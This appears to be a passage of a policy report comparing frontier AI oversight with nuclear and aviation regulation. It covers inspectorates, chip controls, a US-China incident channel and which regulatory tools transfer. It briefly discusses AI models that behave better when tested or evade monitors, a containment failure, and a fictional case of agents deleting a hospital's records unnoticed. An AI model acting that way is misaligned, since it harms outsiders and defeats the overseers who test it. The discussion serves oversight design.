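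The devices should record every file an inspector opens, so that investigators can trace a leak. But the regulator should keep those records, because a developer that could read them might work out which employee had told the inspector where to look.

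## Working across borders

An inspector with full access to a developer's offices has no right to enter a data centre that the developer rents abroad, and a national stop order has no legal force there. A copy of a model can run in any country with enough chips. The victims can also be anywhere, as the Medicare case showed in Australia. Even if a model is never copied abroad, foreign rivals can gain some of its abilities by training on its answers. Fraza's *США обмежують доступ китайських компаній до обчислювальних потужностей для ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report, says that Anthropic has linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected campaigns to do this. The Chinese companies involved have denied some of the accusations. Strict rules in one country could also push risky work into a country with laxer ones.

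### Nuclear material and nuclear accidents

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that governments don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses into weapons. It doesn't license reactors, and its safety standards are mostly advisory. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, members without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. Each government declares what it has, and inspectors count it, seal containers and install cameras. They aim, for example, to detect the loss of 8 kg of separated plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb, within a month.

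Governments that need foreign nuclear fuel and equipment have a strong reason to cooperate, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars members from exporting these to states without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency can also report a violation to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Neither threat stops a government that is willing to accept sanctions and the loss of imports. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Inspectors also missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991, because they visited only the sites Iraq had declared. A later protocol lets them visit undeclared sites, but only in countries that have accepted it.

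Accident warnings depend on a separate treaty. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, the Soviet government told other countries nothing for two days, until a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. If an accident could send significant radiation across a border, the country responsible for the facility must immediately warn the countries at risk, directly or through the IAEA. Each member must name a contact point that answers at any hour. The convention has no penalty for failing to warn, but a government gains little by hiding an accident when its neighbours' instruments will soon detect the radiation. An AI accident would leave no fallout to detect, so a government might be able to hide it.

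### Aviation standards

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency created under a 1944 convention, sets minimum standards for aircraft, pilots and airports. It audits governments rather than airlines, checking whether each country has adequate laws and enough qualified inspectors. ICAO publishes the results but can't ground an aircraft.

Each country certifies the aircraft on its own register, and other ICAO members must accept those certificates if they meet the minimum standards. Accepting a new design is a separate decision, and importing countries usually rely on much of the original regulator's work. European regulators relied on the FAA's work in this way when they first approved the Boeing 737 MAX. After the crashes, they reviewed the design themselves and cleared it in January 2021, two months after the FAA. Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights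 with it until January 2023.

Governments comply with ICAO's standards mainly because their airlines want to fly abroad. The FAA judges whether foreign regulators meet those standards, and airlines from a country whose regulator fails can't add US routes. The FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021, and Mexican airlines couldn't expand their US services until September 2023.

| | IAEA safeguards | Early notification | ICAO |
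|---|---|---|---|
| What the international body does | Checks that nuclear material hasn't gone missing | Passes on warnings | Sets standards and audits governments |
| Who approves the reactor or aircraft | National regulator | National regulator | National regulator, and other countries decide whether to accept a new design |
| What a government risks by not complying | Nuclear imports, UN sanctions | Its reputation | Its airlines' access to foreign routes |

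### An inspectorate for large computing sites

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes linking national AI regulators through an international agency. Each country would regulate its own developers, with extra checks on any model trained with more than about 10^26 arithmetic operations. An International AI Agency would develop common standards, monitor compliance and help spread the benefits of AI. Members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country the agency hadn't found compliant.

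Nuclear safeguards inspectors account for plutonium and don't check reactor safety, although Belfield sometimes describes safeguards that way. Because inspectors don't have to judge whether a plant is well run, their job is much easier to define. An AI inspectorate could start with a similar job, accounting for computing power.

Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, which is realistic for Nvidia's H100. A training run of 10^26 operations would occupy the whole site for 29 days. That is 8 per cent of the site's yearly capacity, so a developer could complete such a run in secret over a year by hiding 8 per cent of its computing. To rule that out, inspectors would have to account for more than 92 per cent of the site's capacity.

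Inspectors can weigh plutonium long after it was produced, but they can't tell by looking at a chip whether it was used for a forbidden computation last month, so they would need continuous records. Belfield describes sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't reply in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the inspector learns this without seeing the work itself. Occasional visits could confirm that nobody had tampered with the chips. Limiting visits to that purpose might ease companies' fears about trade secrets, which led the US drug industry to oppose inspections for biological weapons in the 1990s.

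Such an inspectorate could detect a secret training run, but it wouldn't have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI wasn't hiding its tests. The proposal also assumed that monitoring would be light because a new generation of models would arrive every one or two years, but by mid-2026 the leading model typically lost first place after seven weeks. National inspectors would still have to do the daily work at developers.

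### Accepting evaluations and closing markets

ICAO's approach is better suited to testing models. If developers submitted 45 versions a year and 20 countries each tested every version, evaluators would have to complete 900 reviews a year, and there are already too few good evaluators to complete 45. Under mutual acceptance, one country's institute would test a model and the others would rely on its report. Ten countries and the EU agreed in 2024 to form a network of AI safety institutes, which could be a starting point.

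Countries that rely on another country's evaluation could all inherit its mistakes, as happened with the 737 MAX. Each country should therefore repeat a sample of the tests and check whatever differs locally, such as whether the safeguards work in its own language. It would also need the full evaluation report, but a government that found that a model could break into power grids might not want to share the details, even with allies.

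Governments could use access to their markets to enforce the standards. As Belfield notes, Robert Trager and colleagues have proposed an organisation modelled partly on ICAO that would certify whole jurisdictions instead of inspecting companies. A country could then refuse AI services from jurisdictions that failed, much as the FAA restricts airlines. The EU can already withdraw an individual model from its market, but a rule about jurisdictions would press foreign governments to regulate properly. It would have little effect on a developer that sells only at home, and none on published weights that people have already downloaded. Certification would also have to cover how the home regulator supervises training.

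### How much control chips provide

Belfield's plan relies on chips because so few companies can make them. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three suppliers, compared with 6 to 59 for each type of controlled nuclear equipment. Chips also become outdated quickly, so a country can't depend on a stockpile for long.

The plan would begin with a registry based on reports from six companies. Later, chips could help to prove their location by answering a coded question from an inspector, who would time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so the round trip to a chip 8,000 km away takes at least 80 milliseconds. (Belfield gives the difference as microseconds, which is far too low.) The owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer.

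Recent US controls give some idea of how much chips matter. Chinese developers had been renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that a rule in force since November 19 requires licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the US. According to Fraza, foreign data centres now also need licences to provide large amounts of these chips' computing power to companies from countries the US considers a security concern.

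Reuters' unnamed sources expect the rule to delay the Chinese developer Z.AI's next major model from late 2026 to early 2027 or later. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, expects to need a year or more between major models, instead of six months, if it loses all foreign computing. If these estimates are right, chip controls can slow a frontier developer considerably but not stop it. They are even less effective against someone who already has a trained model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

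The political obstacles are more serious. Today's export controls offer China no reward for regulating its developers well. Belfield's agreement would let a country earn access to chips, but he expects the agency to include US allies but not China at first, because of mutual hostility, Chinese anger over the existing controls and American fears of espionage. The agency would then have no access to most of the important developers outside the US.

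Nuclear history suggests why China might refuse to join later. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews scholarship on the Baruch Plan, which the US presented to the UN after the Second World War. The plan would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear work, but the Soviet Union rejected it as a way to preserve American dominance. According to one study she reviews, the NPT became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and shared an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from other countries.

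China can also reduce its dependence on American chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the Nvidia chips they are allowed to buy under licence while China builds its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thinks China is probably many years behind. That gives the US leverage for now, but using it mainly to preserve an American lead makes it harder to persuade Beijing to accept a later safety agreement.

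### The US-China incident channel

Washington and Beijing have meanwhile agreed on a much smaller step, a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent proposed the alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20 and that the talks excluded chip controls. Both governments announced the channel and the dialogue within a week, with the next exchange due in November. The two announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical except that the American one refers to "SI".

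Progress since then has been hard to see. On November 10 Bessent still described the channel as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, put the next dialogue on November 27. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, and the next day Trump said they would adopt "joint guardrails" on AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement issued after the talks includes that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

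The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that the status of both the dialogue and the channel was still unclear in December. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, urged the two sides to align their definitions of an AI accident and decide which accidents they must report. Three months after the announcement, there was a political commitment but no public evidence of a working channel.

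The two governments still have good reason to finish it. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks how either government would convince the other that AI agents inside its sensitive infrastructure weren't part of a deliberate attack. The US and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons, and in 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate one and risk starting a war.

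An AI agreement could use an equally specific trigger for warnings, such as an agent from one country operating without permission in the other's power, water, hospital or military systems. A government could launch an attack and call it an accident, so each warning should include facts the other side can check, such as the accounts and addresses the agent used and when its operator stopped it. If the intrusion continues after that time, the recipient has good reason to doubt the explanation.

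### One emergency in three countries

Suppose Brackwater AI, the fictional developer, is in California and trains agents on rented servers in Brazil. At 9 a.m. on a Saturday in Tokyo, some of those agents get into a Japanese hospital group's computers and start deleting appointments. It is 9 p.m. on Friday in São Paulo and 4 p.m. in California. Brackwater's monitors miss the intrusion.

| Who knows | Whom they tell | What they can stop | Where the chain can break |
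|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital group | Japanese police and cyber responders | The agents' access to its own systems | It sees a Brazilian address and assumes a criminal is responsible |
| Japanese authorities | Brazilian authorities | Nothing outside Japan | Their 24-hour contact network is for criminal cases, and this may not be a crime |
| Brazilian authorities | Data centre operator | The servers, if the operator agrees or a judge orders it | Finding a judge and the evidence on a Friday night |
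| Data centre operator | Brackwater | Every machine in the building | Its customer on paper may be a reseller |
| Brackwater | Hospital group and US authorities | The model, wherever Brackwater runs it | It is the last company to find out |

The contact network in the table comes from the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, which all three countries have joined. Members can ask each other to preserve data and help with investigations, but the convention doesn't require anyone to switch off a machine. The US government appears in the chain only at the end. No treaty clearly requires it to warn Japan, and no federal AI law lets it order Brackwater to stop.

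If each of the four messages in the chain from the hospital to Brackwater takes two hours, Brackwater gets the last one at midnight in California. At the earlier assumed rate of 70 actions a second, the agents would have taken about 2 million actions by then. Brackwater's plan requires the incident commander to stop the agents within 15 minutes of the first alert.

The cheapest improvement is to shorten the chain of messages. Public registers already list a contact for reporting abuse from most internet addresses, so the hospital could write to the data centre directly. Large data centres would need to staff that contact around the clock and record which developer is responsible for each machine. With two messages instead of four, Brackwater would hear by 8 p.m.

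A treaty modelled on the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident could help, but it would have to specify which government must give the warning. This is usually obvious for a reactor. If an AI system runs on servers in Brazil but its developer is in the US, whichever government learns of the incident first should give the warning, without waiting to establish who is responsible.

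The treaty would also need a rule for stopping the machines. The host country could agree to disconnect them for 24 hours at another member's request, and a judge would review the evidence before any extension. A government might abuse this rule to sabotage a foreign competitor, so any government that made a false request should have to compensate the developer.

If the servers were in China, the chain would be weaker, because China hasn't joined the cybercrime convention. Japan could contact Beijing through diplomats or ask Washington to use the new channel. That channel is bilateral, though, and neither government has said whether it would pass on a warning for anyone else.

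## How far the nuclear and aviation comparisons hold

Anyone who copies nuclear and aviation regulators assumes that those regulators made their industries safer at an acceptable cost. Both industries have good safety records, but it is harder to tell how much of that is due to the regulators.

### The safety records and their causes

Arnold Barnett, a professor at MIT, measures the risk of flying in deaths per passenger boarding. By that measure, the worldwide risk fell from one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, roughly halving each decade (MIT News, *Study*). IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. They killed 394 people on board, about twice the five-year average, but 241 of them died in one Air India crash, so a single year is a poor guide to the trend.

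Aviation's measured safety record also depends on which accidents are counted. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports that the rate of fatal jet accidents fell by 60 per cent between the last two decades. It leaves out the Air India crash, whose cause was still officially undetermined. Including it would add only one fatal accident to the latest decade's 31, but would raise deaths on board by 22 per cent.

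Nuclear accidents are too rare to plot this way. No member of the US public is known to have died from radiation released by a commercial reactor. Chernobyl killed about 30 people within months, and a UN-backed study estimated that up to 4,000 of those most exposed would eventually die of cancer caused by the radiation. Japan's government has attributed one death to radiation from Fukushima, while local authorities linked more than 2,000 to the evacuation and its aftermath. By a common estimate that includes both disasters, nuclear power kills about 0.03 people per terawatt-hour of electricity, and coal kills about 25, mostly through air pollution.

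Better technology explains much of the improvement in aviation safety. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts jets into four generations. Over the past ten years, the third generation, which introduced electronic displays and better navigation, had 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights. The fourth, whose computers keep the aircraft within safe limits, had 0.04. The same regulators oversaw both in the same years, so regulation can't easily explain the gap. Airbus has an interest in the comparison, because its aircraft make 79 per cent of fourth-generation flights. Older jets may also be more likely to fly for airlines with less money, which could explain part of the gap.

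However, some of the technology reached the cockpit because of regulation. After the 1974 crash near Washington, the FAA required airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. In 2000 it required a better version, which compares the aircraft's position with a map of the terrain. Industry engineers invented these devices, and the FAA made sure they were installed even by airlines that would rather not have paid for them.

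Comparing regions gives weaker evidence about regulation. Jets flown by African airlines had a five-year average of 5.37 accidents per million flights, against 0.98 worldwide, according to IATA. Weak regulators may be partly responsible, but so may poor runways and old aircraft. In 2025, airlines on IATA's safety audit register had 0.98 accidents per million flights and other airlines had 2.55, but careful airlines are probably more likely to sign up. Investigating accidents properly doesn't guarantee a good safety record either. The former Soviet states in IATA's data completed the highest share of their accident reports, 81 per cent, but had nearly twice the average accident rate.

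The American record is more favourable to regulation. In the late 1990s the FAA set a goal of cutting the death rate on scheduled US passenger flights by 80 per cent by 2007. NEXTOR (2019), a university research group, compares 1994–96 with 2007–15 and finds that the risk of death per boarding fell by 98 per cent. Barnett's worldwide figure fell by about 84 per cent over a similar period. The FAA shares the credit with airlines and manufacturers, which worked with it, pooled their safety data and agreed on fixes.

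Safety data alone doesn't prevent accidents, though. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that airplanes and helicopters had come close to each other there more than 15,000 times in just over three years. The FAA had those records but had not moved the helicopter route.

Jack Devanney, an engineer who helped design a reactor for the company ThorCon, doubts that the FAA has made flying much safer. He thinks manufacturers are careful because they fear the fate of de Havilland, which never recovered its lead after its Comet jets broke up in flight in the 1950s. But he says Boeing survived the 737 MAX only because it has so little competition. If he is right on both points, a company's self-interest protects people only when customers can easily switch to a competitor, and frontier AI has about as few suppliers as large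 aircraft do.

The aviation comparison also holds only if the people at risk are customers. By Boeing's count, about 96 per cent of the people killed in jet accidents since 1959 were on board. Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare had no part in OpenAI's tests and couldn't have avoided harm by choosing another developer.

Nuclear power offers a better example of self-interest promoting safety. Starting in the late 1990s, regulated utilities sold about half of US reactors to companies that earned money only from the electricity they sold. The economist Catherine Hausman found that safety did not deteriorate after the sales and improved on some measures. A well-maintained reactor breaks down less, so it is safer and more profitable. Monitoring AI agents brings no such reward, since it is expensive and doesn't make the product sell better. Liability probably explains less of the nuclear safety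 record, because since 1957 a legal cap has protected plant owners from the largest losses.

### Did the NRC make nuclear power too expensive?

In a reply to Representative Ro Khanna, Blake Scholl, founder of the aircraft company Boom Supersonic, made the main argument against the nuclear model, which is that the NRC has made new plants too slow and expensive to build. If he is right, the agency's caution has led to deaths as well as higher costs. At the death rates above, a large reactor that replaced coal would save nearly 200 lives a year, though fewer where coal plants have good filters.

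Devanney proposes regulating reactors as the FAA regulates aircraft. The FAA tests prototypes against fixed pass marks. An airframe, for example, must withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service. Devanney wants the NRC to test full-scale prototype reactors the same way, certify the design and the factory, and leave decisions about individual plants to local government.

He also wants to abolish two principles of radiation safety. One is the assumption that even a tiny dose, received slowly, raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. The other is the rule that plants must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", which he says gives designers no fixed target. He also objects to the NRC charging applicants for its reviews, which he thinks rewards slow work, and would instead fund the agency from a small fee on each unit of nuclear electricity.

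Fixed pass marks are the best part of Devanney's proposal, because a company can design to meet them. He exaggerates how fixed the FAA's rules are, since its airworthiness directives regularly require changes to aircraft already in service. His complaint about fees also seems overstated, because Congress sets the NRC's budget. A fee on electricity sold would give the regulator a stake in the industry's growth, the kind of conflict Congress tried to end when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission.

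There is a strong case for blaming finance, weak demand and bad construction. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 large reactors, and their owners finished only two, at Vogtle in Georgia. Cheap natural gas and flat demand for electricity had made most of the others poor investments. Vogtle's builders started before the detailed design was complete, the reactor supplier went bankrupt, and the cost rose from about $14 billion to about $35 billion. France has a different regulator, and its Flamanville reactor still took 17 years to build.

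Demand was already a problem in the 1970s, when utilities cancelled dozens of reactors before the Three Mile Island accident as growth in electricity use slowed and interest rates rose. Researchers led by Philip Eash-Gates at MIT traced more than half of the rise in construction costs from 1976 to 1987 to "soft" factors outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. The NRC may still have contributed to the rise, because safety rules can create some of that supervision.

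The effects of finance and regulation on cost are also hard to separate because regulatory delays can add interest. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion at 8 per cent interest, in equal amounts at the end of each year of construction. If construction takes five years, it owes $11.7 billion at the end. If it takes ten, it owes $14.5 billion, even if the concrete and labour cost the same. An accountant would call the extra $2.8 billion a finance cost even if a regulator had caused the whole delay.

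The case of NuScale, which designs small reactors, supports both sides. The company spent about $500 million developing its first design and getting it through the NRC, which certified it in January 2023. Ten months later, NuScale and a group of Utah utilities cancelled the first plant because the expected price of its power had risen and too few buyers had signed up.

The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) takes the opposite view to Scholl's. It argues that the central federal framework Congress created in 1954 helped the US lead in nuclear technology, and do so safely. But for the first 20 years the regulator was the Atomic Energy Commission, which also promoted the industry, so the early growth is weak evidence for a strict and independent regulator.

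The NRC probably added a lot to construction costs in the 1970s and 1980s by changing its requirements while plants were under construction. Since then, its rules have generally required it to show that a change it imposes on an existing plant would substantially improve safety. An AI regulator could avoid the earlier mistake by setting its requirements before a training run starts and changing them during the run only if it learns of a new danger.

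### Faster licensing since 2024

The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to say that its regulation should not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. The Act also required lower hourly fees for companies developing advanced reactors, and the NRC has since cut those fees by more than half. President Trump's order of May 2025, which set the 18-month limit on reviews, also directed the NRC to reconsider both radiation principles that Devanney attacks.

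The NRC's reviews have become faster. In May 2025 it approved a more powerful version of NuScale's reactor after a review of less than two years. Its staff also finished the safety review of TerraPower's Wyoming plant months ahead of the original schedule. But TerraPower doesn't expect to produce power until about 2030, so nobody knows yet whether faster approval leads to cheaper plants. It is also unclear whether reviewers working to a deadline missed something. Since 2025 the NRC has also had to send its significant rules to the White House before issuing them, which makes it less independent.

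### Looking beyond the NRC and the FAA

Hatz reviewed 43 works on nuclear lessons for AI, which fall into four groups: the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and safety regulation within a country. The last group is fairly new and the most relevant to an oversight body. Hatz finds this group "quite optimistic" that AI regulators can adapt methods from nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Many of the other works draw their lessons from nuclear weapons, and those lessons are of little use for working out how to inspect a company.

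Critics often reject the comparison because the technologies differ, but Hatz argues that a precedent doesn't have to be closely similar to supply concepts, warn of mistakes and make it possible to discuss ambitious proposals. That is a good reason to study nuclear history, but copying a particular regulatory tool requires closer similarity. A regulator can learn from the failure of the Baruch Plan whatever AI is like, whereas a failure-rate calculation is valid only if AI systems fail in the way it assumes.

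In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) looked for other models among US federal agencies. They scored agencies on how many restrictions their rules contain, how many staff have doctorates, how heavily they fine large companies, and how often their rules mention assessing risk and uncertainty. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) came first, with nearly twice the score of the Federal Reserve. The NRC and the FAA scored at the 98th and 96th percentiles. The researchers were suggesting agencies to study and did not endorse any of them or argue against the nuclear and aviation models.

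Unlike the NRC, the EPA regulates hazards whose effects are uncertain, such as chemicals that might cause cancer. It also has more experience of punishing powerful companies. Since 2000 it has imposed about $37 billion in fines on companies now in the S&P 500, compared with about $55 million for the NRC. The NRC's lower total doesn't necessarily mean it is weak, because the agency can shut down a plant, which may cost the owner far more than a fine.

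The search has clear limits. Three of its five measures count words in regulations, and rules on hemp farming and train horns ranked near the top. The researchers also tried to find agencies that deal well with rare catastrophes, but discarded the data as unreliable. Two of the five experts they interviewed thought that no US agency explicitly tries to guard against such risks.

Perhaps the most useful model they suggest is the FAA office that licenses commercial rocket launches, which they say nobody had yet studied as a model for advanced AI. A company can lose many rockets in testing as long as the expected number of public casualties stays below one in 10,000 launches. Many rockets carry equipment to destroy them if they leave their permitted path. AI developers similarly need to let agents misbehave in tests without harming outsiders. This approach depends on containment, which failed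 at OpenAI in July.

### Testing the differences

**Stable designs.** Jets of the generation introduced in 1980 still made 41 per cent of flights in 2025. A type certificate lasting that long would be of little use for AI models. Repair directives would work better for AI than they do in aviation, because a developer can update every copy on its own servers in a day, while airlines have to bring in each aircraft for repair.

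Because the physics of wing failure is known, engineers can infer that a wing that withstands 1.5 times the expected load will also withstand the ordinary load. Nobody has a comparable theory that ranks tasks by difficulty for an AI model, so a model that passes a hard test may fail an easier one. Safety margins and fault trees are therefore much less reliable for AI. Physical barriers lose less of their reliability, since removing a network cable blocks that connection whatever the agent was trying to do.

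**Accident statistics.** Aviation regulators can calculate accident rates because they have records of tens of millions of flights a year. Outsiders have no comparable count for AI agents. If disclosed incidents doubled next year, they couldn't tell whether agents were behaving worse, more agents were in use, or monitoring had improved. This makes it harder to set insurance prices and limits on accident rates. Investigators can still learn a great deal from a single case, as the NTSB does.

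Emergency planners draw a zone of about ten miles around a US nuclear plant for evacuation or shelter. An AI agent can harm people on another continent, so local emergency zones don't work for AI, and duties to warn victims become more important.

Unlike a reactor, an AI model may recognise a test and behave better during it, or find a way around its monitor. Hatz's review doesn't discuss this difference, which may matter more than any other. The difference weakens every tool that relies on the model's observed behaviour, including approval tests and replays before a restart. Logs that the model can't alter and stop controls it can't reach remain useful.

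Nuclear security is a better guide to AI containment than nuclear safety. The NRC requires plants to defend against armed attackers who may have help from an insider. At least once every three years, a mock attack force tests each plant's guards while NRC inspectors watch. An AI regulator could similarly use its own AI systems to attack an isolated copy of a developer's sandbox and monitors, instead of relying on the developer's tests.

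The FAA gave airlines until 2005 to install the terrain warnings it required in 2000. AI changes so fast that a rule naming a particular monitor and allowing five years to install it would be out of date long before the deadline. Detailed technical rules are therefore a poor choice for a statute. A power to inspect would last longer, and so would general duties, such as a duty to be able to stop every agent.

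There are only about six frontier AI developers, so a regulator can give each its own team of inspectors, which the FAA couldn't do for every airline. But having so few firms makes anonymous reporting and comparisons between companies less effective. The most severe penalty, closing a developer, is also harder to use because it would affect far more customers than grounding one small airline. The regulator therefore needs milder sanctions, such as suspending one computing cluster.

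The first nuclear regulators inherited scientists and laboratories from a government programme, but most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. This weakens oversight most when regulators delegate safety work to those companies, as the 737 MAX case showed. It matters least for simple checks, such as timing a shutdown drill, which an inspector can do without advanced training.

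### Which tools transfer

The most heavily weighted difference in the table is that an AI system may deceive its inspector. If researchers learned to detect such deception reliably, approval tests would move much closer to the first group.

| Tool | Does it transfer? | Reason, or change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent accident investigation | Yes | One well-recorded case can reveal the cause |
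| A person on shift who can stop the work alone | Yes | The decision doesn't depend on how the technology works |
| Unannounced drills with an outside examiner | Yes | The result is a time that anyone can measure |
| Keeping the regulator apart from promotion of the industry | Yes | The conflict of interest is the same |
| Legal protection for staff who speak to inspectors | Yes | Employees often learn of problems first |
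| Approval before operation | With changes | Start before training, and repeat when an agent gains abilities or access |
| Resident inspectors | With changes | Assign them to a company and its logs, not to a building |
| Defence in depth | With changes | The layers must not share an account or depend on the same model |
| Mock attacks | With changes | Use AI attackers in isolation, and repeat with each stronger model |
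| Orders to repair a product in service | With changes | They work for models on the developer's servers, but not for published weights |
| Delegated checks | With changes | Allow them only for settled methods that outsiders can repeat |
| Near-miss reporting | With changes | Inspectors need the full logs, because anonymity is hard with six firms |
| Compulsory insurance | With changes | Begin with break-ins and other losses common enough to price |
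| Failure rates calculated from parts | No | A model has no parts with known failure rates |
| A design certificate that lasts for decades | No | The product changes within weeks |
| Pass marks that the regulator may never raise | No | Models outgrow the tests |
| Emergency zones around a site | No | The harm doesn't depend on distance |
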